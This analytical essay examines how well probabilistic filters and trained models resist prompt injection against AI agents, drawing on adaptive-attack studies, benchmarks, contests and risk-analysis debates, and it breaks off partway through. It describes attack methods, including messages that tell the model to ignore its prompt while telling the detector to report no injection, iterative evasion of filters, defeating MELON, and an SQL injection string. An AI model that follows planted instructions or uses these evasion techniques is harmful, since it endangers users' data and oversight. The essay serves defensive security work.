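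If two filters each miss 1% of hostile messages, both will miss only 0.01% if their errors are independent, but the full 1% if the same messages fool both. Between these extremes, the joint miss rate is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the miss rate of each filter and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of only 0.1 gives 0.11%, eleven times the independent figure. An operator who wants to claim that the pair catches 99.99% of hostile messages therefore has to run both filters on the same messages and count the joint misses, rather than multiply the two manufacturers' miss rates.

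The joint miss rate is still an average over a test set, and an attacker will look for messages that every defense misses. In his 2022 post, Willison reproduced an attack by Marco Bueno that tells the model to ignore its prompt, then asks the injection detector to report that no injection took place. One message can work on both the model and the detector if the detector is also a language model that reads the message.

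An attacker may also be able to defeat the filters one at a time. Getting past two independent filters by blind guessing takes about 10,000 attempts on average. But if the system reveals which filter blocked a message, the attacker can try variations until one passes the first filter, which takes about 100 attempts, and then keep the successful part while varying the rest. If this works, about 100 more attempts may be enough to pass the second filter. Operators can make this harder by returning the same response whichever filter blocks the message.

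### Risk assessment when the adversary does research

Risk analysts had a similar dispute about terrorism. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for hazards such as nuclear reactor accidents, assigns a probability to each event that could lead to a loss and combines them into an expected loss. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted it for terrorist threats. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008), a National Research Council committee objected that the department's assessment modelled terrorists' decisions as random events. As one alternative, the committee proposed a model in which the defender invests first, and the attacker then observes the investments and picks the most damaging attack. The defender therefore chooses the investments that minimise the maximum expected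 damage.

Ezell and colleagues defended the probabilistic method in 2010. They argued that expected consequences are a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk, and calculated them by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and its consequences. They wrote that every probability is conditional on what the assessor knows, and saw no fundamental difference in this respect between a terrorist and a natural hazard.

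The operations researcher Gerald Brown and the risk analyst Tony Cox argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that an attacker acts on what the attacker knows, which may be more than the defender knows. In one of their examples, an attacker can carry out plan A or plan B but not both. Both sides know that A has a 30% chance of success and B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can either protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or protect lightly against both, which cuts the toll of either to 200,000.

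A conventional assessment predicts that the attacker will choose plan B, since it is twice as likely to succeed. On that prediction, the defender should spend the whole budget on protecting against B, which saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, compared with 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 if the budget is split.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and then the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Protecting against B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the budget now saves 480,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. Splitting has become the better decision only because the attacker can do research, since the defender's information and both success probabilities have not changed. An attacker who tests messages on a private copy of a filter is doing the same kind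 of research.

Publishing an estimate of attack risk can also make it wrong, because attackers can read it and change their plans, whereas publishing a hazard map doesn't affect earthquakes. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who has read the ranking picks the middle one, expecting that the defender has prepared for the top two and that the bottom two are unlikely to work.

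Ezell objected in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack. He added that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work at the scale of real terrorism risk analysis, and that some models are useful even though all models are wrong.

Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. They pointed to an example in which past attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and those of type B only 11%, so the defender strengthens the defences against A. The defender doesn't know that the attackers include elite and ordinary members, that the elite had mostly used type A, and that type B works better within each group.

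| Attackers | Success rate of type A | Success rate of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 91% (10 of 11) |
| Ordinary | 5% (5 of 100) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |
| All | 46% (505 of 1,100) | 11% (110 of 1,011) |

If the new defences push the attackers towards type B, their success rate roughly doubles in both groups. An email filter's statistics could be misleading in the same way. If skilled attackers have mostly used hidden text in attachments and amateurs have mostly used plain requests, plain requests will look harmless in the filter's record, even if a skilled attacker would succeed more often with them.

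Brown and Cox answered the complaint about toy examples by saying that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. That is logically correct, and their examples do refute the claim that probabilities work the same way for terrorists as for natural hazards. But the examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how often the method leads to bad decisions in practice. Brown and Cox also didn't reject probability altogether. They wrote that the usefulness of probabilistic risk assessment depends on how analysts do it, and they recommended robust decisions that hedge against uncertainty about what an attacker knows.

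In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua assign probabilities to the attacker's choices but derive them from a model of the attacker's own decision, including uncertainty about what the attacker wants and believes. This avoids the assumption, common in game theory, that each side knows the other's preferences and beliefs. However, the attacker's decision may depend on what the attacker expects the defender to do, which may in turn depend on what the defender expects the attacker to do, so the analyst has to stop at some point and guess. For an email assistant, such a model could help predict which users attackers will target, but it wouldn't show which sentences get past the filter.

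Whether a defender faces chance or a strategic opponent also affects where the defender should spend money. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide a limited budget among several sites, assuming that each unit spent reduces the damage by a constant amount. The best policy against chance concentrates the money on the sites where it has the most effect, while the best policy against a strategic opponent spreads it to lower the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing a budget in proportion.

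Suppose 90% of the hostile text in last year's mail was in message bodies, 9% in attachments and 1% in calendar invitations. A team trying to catch as much of the same mix as possible would focus almost entirely on message bodies, and its measured catch rate would rise. An attacker who learns this can put the next injection in a calendar invitation.

### Why a PIN is different from a filter

Cryptographers and banks also accept some chance of failure, so a supporter of filters may fairly ask why a 99% success rate is inadequate when a four-digit PIN is acceptable. If a bank chooses the PIN at random and its machines allow three tries, a thief with a stolen card has a 3 in 10,000 (0.03%) chance of guessing it.

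This is much smaller than 1%, but the more important difference is where the randomness comes from. The bank chose the PIN at random and kept it secret, so every guess has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. In a filter test, the randomness is in the selection of hostile messages, and a real attacker makes that selection. The 1 in 10,000 is an average over the PINs the bank might have chosen, and it holds even for the thief's best guess. The filter's 1% is an average over messages, so an attacker who sends the most effective message might get through every time.

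The guarantee weakens if the secret isn't fully random. When customers choose their own PINs, for example, a thief can start with 1234 and the cardholder's birthday. The guarantee disappears without the limit on guesses, because a thief who can try all 10,000 four-digit PINs is certain to find the right one.

Encryption has no such limit, because an attacker who has copied an encrypted file can try keys in private until their money runs out. The protection comes from the number of possible keys. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and a machine that tested a billion keys a second for a century would get through about one in 10^20 of them. This calculation covers only plain guessing. Most ciphers also rely on the assumption that nobody has a much faster method, an assumption cryptographers have publicly tried to refute for decades. If it holds, the bound on the chance of success applies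 to every attacker within a given computing budget, whatever messages they choose.

Filters built on language models can be random too, since the same model may give different verdicts on the same text. This randomness belongs to the defender, but it doesn't provide a similar bound, because the chance of getting through varies between messages and nobody knows how high it is for the best message an attacker could write. An operator could try secretly picking one of ten filters at random for each message. If no message could pass more than one of the ten, every message would fail at least 90% of the time, whoever wrote it. But the operator would have to establish that no message can pass two or more, and a test on known attacks can't do that.

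### When a probabilistic defence gives security

The PIN example can be generalized. Let *q* be the highest chance of success that any single attempt can have, whatever the attacker writes and whatever they have learned from earlier failures. Let *k* be the largest number of attempts the attacker can make, and *C* the largest loss that one success can cause the defender. The chance of at least one success is then at most *kq*, and the expected loss is at most *kqC*. Both limits hold even if the attempts are not independent. A probabilistic defence gives security against that attacker if the defender has good grounds for all three numbers and can tolerate the resulting chance of success and expected loss.

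A bank can meet these conditions. Random PINs fix *q*, the machine enforces *k*, and a daily withdrawal limit keeps *C* small. A thief with 10,000 stolen cards will probably get into about three accounts, and the bank can afford to refund those customers.

The email assistant with a 99% filter does not meet these conditions. Its 1% failure rate is an average over a test set, so *q* is unknown and could be close to 1. Blocking a sender after three suspicious messages doesn't limit *k* to three, because an attacker can get a new address for free, and one with a copy of the filter can practise without sending anything. *C* is large because nobody can recall a salary file once a stranger has it, and *C* grows with the number of users if one message works on all of them. Even if 1% were a true upper limit for every message, the probability of at least one success in three attempts could be up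 to 3%, a hundred times the figure for the PIN.

A correctly applied parameterised query makes *q* zero for SQL injection, so an attacker who made a million attempts would still fail. A rule that mail may go only to the user's contacts also makes *q* zero for sending the file directly to a stranger's address, although it doesn't stop other kinds of harm. Willison wants security fixes to have this property, which no test score can guarantee.

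Willison's failing grade is therefore fair for a filter whose 99% comes from a test set, when attempts take little effort and one success does serious damage. It is too harsh as a general rule about percentages. A defence that stopped 99% of attempts by any attacker could be adequate where the attacker gets one try and the loss is small. Even a filter without that guarantee may be adequate when *C* is close to zero, as in his example of a chatbot user who types something malicious and gets a strange answer that only they see.

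## How filters fare against attackers who adapt

A filter's catch rate usually comes from a static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks that weren't written with that filter in mind. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries a message, observes what happens and rewrites it to get past the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2026.

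### Four kinds of probabilistic defence

One common defence is a separate classifier that reads each message before the agent does. It gives the message a score, and the software blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard and a detector from the company Protect AI are small language models trained on both harmless text and known injections. Google's Model Armor is a proprietary detector.

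A filter's threshold sets the balance between missed attacks and blocked honest messages. Suppose an inbox receives 10,000 messages a year, ten of them hostile. At a high threshold, the filter might catch seven of the ten and wrongly block 0.1% of the honest mail, or about ten messages. At a lower threshold, it might catch nine but block 2% of the honest mail, or about 200 messages. The lower threshold stops two more attacks but blocks about 190 more honest messages, and over 95% of the mail it blocks is harmless. A better classifier improves this tradeoff, but no threshold separates the two groups completely if some hostile messages score lower than some honest ones. Such overlap is likely with injections, since a thief can ask for a file in the same words as a colleague.

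Prompt-level defences leave the message in place and change the text around it. Spotlighting marks which parts of the prompt to trust and tells the model to treat them accordingly. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, so the email assistant reads the request for a summary again after the last email. Both are easy to install, but they work only if the model follows them.

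Developers can also train the model itself to ignore embedded instructions. StruQ and MetaSecAlign generated example injections and trained a model to continue with the user's task when it met one, in the hope that it would generalise to attacks it had never seen.

The remaining kind of filter relies on a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and an instruction to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, Data Sentinel flags the text, because something in it has probably diverted the model. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with one to summarise what the tools returned. If the email assistant tries to forward the salary file in both runs, the order probably came from the mail, not the user.

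### The AgentDojo benchmark

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that many developers use to test such defences. It simulates four environments: an office workspace (with email, calendar and files), a Slack messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and attacker goals, such as getting the agent to email a security code to a stranger. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases from 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals.

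In each case, the benchmark plants the injection somewhere a third party could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. After the agent has run, ordinary code checks the simulated environment to see whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. They measure the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share of cases in which it completes the task correctly despite an attack, and the attack success rate, the share of cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

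The standard attack in the AgentDojo benchmark is a fixed message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. In 2024, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and adding a detector cut the rate to 8%. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo to let others add adaptive attacks. But Ma, Li and colleagues observe in *AutoDojo* (2026) that developers have mostly tested their defences against the fixed attacks supplied with such benchmarks.

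### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, all of which repeat a cycle of proposing candidate texts, scoring them, selecting the best and revising them. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to replace. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for texts that come closer to the goal. Search attacks keep a pool of promising texts and have a language model write variations on them. In the fourth family, people wrote the attacks, and more than 500 of them entered an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

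The researchers assumed a strong attacker. For each defence, they picked the attacks they thought most likely to work and gave the attacker plenty of computing power. The attacker's access ranged from the model's full internals to its outputs alone. These assumptions follow a convention in security research, where the aim is to find out whether a defence can fail at all rather than how much effort it takes to break. The search attack could query the defended agent up to 800 times per case, and when it faced a classifier it also received the classifier's score and verdict. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded to their text.

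The researchers tested eight of the twelve defences against the search attack, using 80 cases from AgentDojo. They left out its banking environment, which they considered less realistic. The table shows the results for seven of these defences on two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | User tasks completed without attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Cases where the fixed attack succeeded (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Cases where the search attack succeeded (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Cases where the search attack succeeded (GPT-5 Mini) |
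|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

In the study, the fixed attack succeeded against Spotlighting in as few as 1% of cases, but the search attack succeeded in over 95%. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model, which already resisted the fixed attack in 95% of cases without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting hardly helped even against the fixed attack.

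The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, the eighth defence, rose from the 2% its developers had reported on AgentDojo to 96%. MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing the two models shows the effect of the training. In Nasr and colleagues' own tests, the fixed attack succeeded in 35% of cases against the original model and 5% against the retrained one. The search attack succeeded in 100% of cases against the original and 96% against the retrained model, though the median number of queries before a first success rose from 14 to 37.

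Among the classifiers, only PIGuard kept the search attack's success rate below 90% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But with PIGuard or Protect AI in place, the agent completed 39% of its user tasks instead of 74%, because the filters also removed harmless content that it needed. PromptGuard lowered task completion by only two percentage points but stopped few attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if its operator made it lenient enough for practical use. Many of the texts that got past the classifiers contained nothing obviously malicious and presented the attacker's task as a routine step in an office procedure.

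The hidden tests failed too. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker knew its design. An informed attacker could write instructions that applied only when the agent was working on the user's real task, so nothing suspicious happened in the second run. The researchers attacked Data Sentinel by redefining the task it was supposed to protect. They got the model to do the attacker's text-classification task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

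StruQ failed in every case tested. The two remaining defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

Contestants as a group did better than the search attack. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in every one. This compares a single run of a program with the combined attempts of many people. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack. A defence could also make individual attempts much less likely to work without stopping the group. In one challenge on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it.

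Defences for image classifiers had already failed in the same way. Ma and colleagues recount that many defences that did well against fixed attacks broke once somebody adapted the attack, and that a study in 2020 broke thirteen whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, add that the image problem is still largely unsolved even though researchers usually limited the attacker to tiny changes in each pixel, whereas the author of an injection can write anything.

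### Stronger models, layers and poorer attackers

The results for GPT-5 Mini are less one-sided. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, even without a defence, so a static test on this model could not have shown whether a defence worked. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases with no added defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise these rates, but their figures show that some defences helped protect a model that was already harder to attack.

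The study mostly tested defences one at a time, while a careful operator would use several. In the detailed results, the closest it came to layering was adding one outer defence to MetaSecAlign's model. The search attack still succeeded in 64% of cases when that defence was PIGuard and in 84% when it was MELON. Nasr and colleagues report that attacks also got past combinations of detectors. But these results don't show how well a full set of measures would work, especially one that limits the agent's permissions.

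The scores also can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original test procedure, and those procedures define a successful attack differently. StruQ's 100% counts attacks that made the model print a chosen phrase, while PIGuard's 71% counts only attacks that made the agent carry out the attacker's tool calls.

Few criminals would get 800 tries at a single case and see the classifier's score after each one. But when the search attack succeeded, the median number of queries was only 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. An attacker could easily make that many while practising on their own account.

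Ma and colleagues tested an attacker with fewer resources. Their program revises each injection only six times, guided only by how often each version succeeded. It has no information about the agent's defence or the user's request. Against an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o mini behind PIGuard, the fixed attack never succeeded, but the revised attacks succeeded in 28% of cases. Without a defence, the revised attacks succeeded in 52%, so PIGuard cut their success rate by almost half. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with PIGuard, they succeeded in only 4.6%. A filter can therefore help somewhat against a low-effort attacker, though testing with the fixed attack alone greatly overstated PIGuard's protection on GPT-4o mini, the weaker model.

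The success of the revised attacks also depends on what the user asks for. They got past PIGuard and reached their goal in 17% of cases when the request to the GPT-4o mini agent spelled out the action and its details, and in 54% when the user told the agent to do whatever some document said. An injection in such a document doesn't have to look like an instruction to the model, because it can pass as one more item on a to-do list. Asking the email assistant to deal with everything the landlord has asked for is therefore riskier than asking it to tell the user's partner the flight number.

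### Learning from failed attempts

More attempts give an attacker more chances to be lucky and more opportunities to learn. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tried to separate the effects of luck and learning. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers every earlier round, but the defender starts afresh each time. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles and ran each pairing five times per scenario, making 945 contests.

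In the first round, the attacker won 0% of contests against Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 15 rounds, the figures were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and they were still rising. To find out how much of this increase came from learning rather than repetition, Jain and colleagues ran another experiment on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while one that had the same 15 attempts but no record of them won none.

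Memory also helped the defender. In a similar experiment, attackers won 57% of contests against defenders that started afresh and 31% against defenders that remembered the earlier rounds. An assistant might therefore benefit from keeping a record of suspicious messages, but only if the attacker practises on that assistant rather than on one in a separate account.

The researchers also tested a prompt-level defence, a paragraph telling the model to prefer the main task description when later additions contradict it. Across six scenarios, it cut the attacker's wins from 41% to 26% of contests, but the improvement was very uneven. In two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, the attacker's wins fell from 23 to none in 90 contests. In another, where the defender had to keep a password secret, the attacker won 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

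Attacks that work on one model often fail on others, which is another problem for static tests. When Jain and colleagues replayed the message sequences from 62 successful attacks, they worked in 67% of trials against the same model but in only 12% against the other models. A model can therefore look safe against attacks collected on another model simply because nobody has tailored the attacks to it.

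These experiments measured what the models wrote, because the defenders had no working tools. The attacking models also sometimes refused to write attacks, which would make the defenders look stronger than they are.

### Newer models and better attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest hosted by Gray Swan AI, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas. However, they could see the conversation their text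 would enter, an advantage that real attackers don't usually have.

Automated attacks with modest budgets have had more trouble with strong models. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, ran two well-known jailbreaking methods on 80 AgentDojo cases. The better one succeeded in about 45% of trials against a small open model, but in under 5% against OpenAI's GPT-5. But when they repeated the process four times, at least one attack succeeded in up to 30% of the cases. Attacks developed on the small model almost never worked on GPT-5, so an attacker targeting a particular commercial model may have to develop attacks on that model.

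Hofer and colleagues looked for a single injection that would work across many tasks. Against GPT-5, the success rate was 0.4% when GPT-5 mini wrote the attacks and 4.7% when GPT-5 wrote them. An unchanged defence can therefore become less effective as attackers get access to better models.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found the same effect with much newer models. By autumn 2026, attacks from the human contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To test whether developers had solved the problem, the researchers, at Google DeepMind, built an attacker out of 16 AI agents that worked in pairs, shared notes and could see which texts had come closest to success. The swarm had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios.

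When Google's Gemini 4 Argon ran the swarm, the attack eventually succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon itself in 34 of the 100 scenarios, 13 of them within the first 150 attempts. It succeeded in at least 90 scenarios against each of the other six models (three Gemini Flash models and the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). When weaker Gemini models ran the swarm, the attack never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, so a developer who tested it only with those attackers would have recorded no successes.

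Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters that normally surround the Gemini models, so their main results reflect only the models' training. They also gave the attacker harmless goals unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor. A model that accepts such an order might still refuse to send a salary file to a stranger. The researchers chose these goals to test whether a model ignores orders from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises a crime, and they point out that an attacker can sometimes assemble a harmful action from harmless steps. In a smaller test with Google's outer defences switched on, a version of the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases within 25 attempts.

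Persistent attacks also defeated models that had to keep a secret. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations of defences against an automated attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their default safety settings on, leaked all their secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also leaked all of its secrets. The only defence that worked was a check in the application's own code, which examined each reply before the user received it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. That check applied to the model's replies, and the experiment did not cover agents that send mail or use other tools.

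## Arguments that no input filter can be complete

An input filter is complete if it blocks every hostile message and lets honest ones through. The second condition excludes filters that simply block everything. Attackers have beaten most of the filters researchers have tested, but somebody might build a better one. A government security agency, a group of cryptographers and a group of machine learning researchers have each given reasons to doubt that any filter will ever be complete.

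Arguments of this kind can show that some message will always get past the filter, or that attackers can easily find such a message. These conclusions differ because an attack can exist and still be infeasible to find, like the key to an encrypted file. Let *W*(*d*, *B*) be the largest loss an attacker can cause with a budget *B*. The existence of an attack means only that *W* reaches 1 for some *B*, which may be extremely large. A filter fails in practice if *W* reaches 1 for a small *B*.

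### A database query and a prompt

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that the familiar comparison between the two attacks is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a fix that may not exist.

Suppose a mail program lets Anna search her messages by sender. The program inserts whatever she types into a prepared command. If she types `bob`, the database receives this query:

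`SELECT subject FROM mail WHERE owner = 'anna' AND sender = 'bob'`

If she types `' OR '1'='1` instead, it receives this one:

`SELECT subject FROM mail WHERE owner = 'anna' AND sender = '' OR '1'='1'`

Anna's first quotation mark closes the field early, so the database treats the rest of her text as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every row in the table meets the condition, and Anna gets the subject lines of everybody's mail.

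With a parameterised query, the program first sends `SELECT subject FROM mail WHERE owner = ? AND sender = ?`. The database fixes the structure of this command before it receives the two values, so nothing Anna types can change the command. It then looks for a sender whose name is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

A prompt has no equivalent of the question mark that holds the place of data in a parameterized SQL query, since markers around an email don't stop its words from influencing the next tool call. David C writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Detectors, markers and special training are all attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and should instead reduce its likelihood and impact.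 According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, he fears a repeat of the 2010s, when SQL injection led to breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government.

The premise about databases is sound, because a database can keep a value separate from the command without interpreting the value. The email assistant, however, has to interpret the mail, and a user who asks it to do what the landlord's email requests wants the email to determine the action. A perfect equivalent of the parameterised query would therefore also block some legitimate tasks. This difference makes the comparison with SQL less exact, but it gives developers even less reason to expect a similar fix.

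The premise that a model has no boundary between instructions and data is more disputable. It is true of current models if it means that nothing enforces a boundary. But a boundary can sometimes be added later, even when instructions and data share a medium. Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and for decades attackers exploited this by writing data that the processor then ran as code. Chip makers eventually added a way to mark areas of memory whose contents the processor does not run as code.

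Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, draw the same parallel and try to prove the premise mathematically. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, and the word "send" gets the same numbers whether the user or a stranger wrote it. Those numbers alone can't reveal the source. Later stages of the model mix in position and context, so the numbers for user text and email text may drift apart. If both sources are equally likely, the best possible guess about the source is wrong with probability

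½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 if the distributions never overlap. A TV of 0.98, for instance, gives an error rate of 1%.

The proof shows that the distributions overlap at the first stage, but Pant and colleagues only assume some overlap at the later stages, where the model settles on a tool call. Developers could try to remove that later overlap by training, or they could build models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also concerns whether a model makes the same decision about tools however a given content is encoded. This is slightly different from resistance to injection, because an assistant that obeyed every planted instruction in every encoding would also meet that requirement.

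### Teaching models to rank instructions

Training offers the most direct reply to the NCSC's argument, because the missing boundary would matter much less if a model reliably learned to rank its sources of instruction. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's recent attempt to teach this ranking. Under its definition, the model starts with all possible responses and keeps those that satisfy the system's instructions. It then narrows the set by applying the developer's instructions, the user's, and finally those in tool output, ignoring any instruction that no remaining response could satisfy.

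Taken literally, this rule is too lax for an email assistant. A planted order to forward the salary file doesn't conflict with a request for a summary, since the assistant can do both. The rule would therefore allow the forwarding unless a higher-ranking instruction forbade it. The assistant also needs to learn that an email has no authority to start new tasks.

Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with conflicting instructions, such as keeping a PIN secret despite a lower-ranking message designed to extract it. For each task, an attacking model without safety training wrote a message, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it. Ordinary code then graded GPT-5-Mini's response to the final message, and the training rewarded GPT-5-Mini for obeying the higher-ranking instruction.

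The share of attacks resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal static test, which uses injections that try to make an agent send malicious emails or do other harm. It rose only from 88% to 91% on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attacks as they went, offering a shared bounty, usually $510, for beating each combination of model and task type.

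| Defender | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second model checking responses | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

These attackers worked on the training tasks, not on agents with tools, so the 11.7% doesn't estimate the risk to an email assistant. But like other defences with perfect scores on static tests, the trained model failed against some adaptive attacks. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack the improved defender, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed throughout training.

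*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) explains that a learned ranking can fail because the model overlooks the higher-ranking instruction, misjudges which instruction takes precedence, or reasons correctly but still gives a response that breaks the rule. Training can also make mislabelled text more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model that has learned to trust the user's role gives more weight to any text labelled as the user's. An attacker who can forge that label, or exploit a mistake in the software that assigns it, therefore gains more from a well-trained model than from one that ignores labels.

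The NCSC's argument gives good reason to expect that some message will always succeed against current models, because nothing in their design rules it out, but such messages may still be hard to find. David C's remark that an attacker can rephrase a message in infinitely many ways is a strong objection to a list of banned phrases, but a trained model may resist most of the rephrasings. Here one programme of training cut the success rate per attempt to about a quarter, so the effort an attack takes depends heavily on the model.

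### Hiding an instruction from a faster filter

An operator can use a separate filter to try to remove hostile text before it reaches the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to argue that such a filter can't always succeed if it is much faster than the model it protects.

Their Theorem 1 applies to any program that generates a wide variety of innocent prompts. For each such program, there is a language model and a second program that generates, about as quickly, hostile prompts that can make the model produce harmful output. If time-lock puzzles exist, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the hostile prompts from the innocent ones.

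A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the maker picks two large prime numbers *p* and *q* and publishes their product *n*, a starting number *r* and a number of steps *t*. The solver has to square *r*, divide by *n*, keep the remainder, square that, and so on *t* times, which gives

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*.

Extra computers don't help much, because each step needs the result of the one before. The maker has a shortcut, because anyone who knows *p* and *q* can replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

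With *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 3 and *t* = 10, for example, the solver starts with 3 and squares ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77, and ends up with 4. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and only has to calculate 3^4 = 81, which also leaves 4 after division by 77. Real puzzles require far more squarings and use primes so large that nobody can recover them from *n*.

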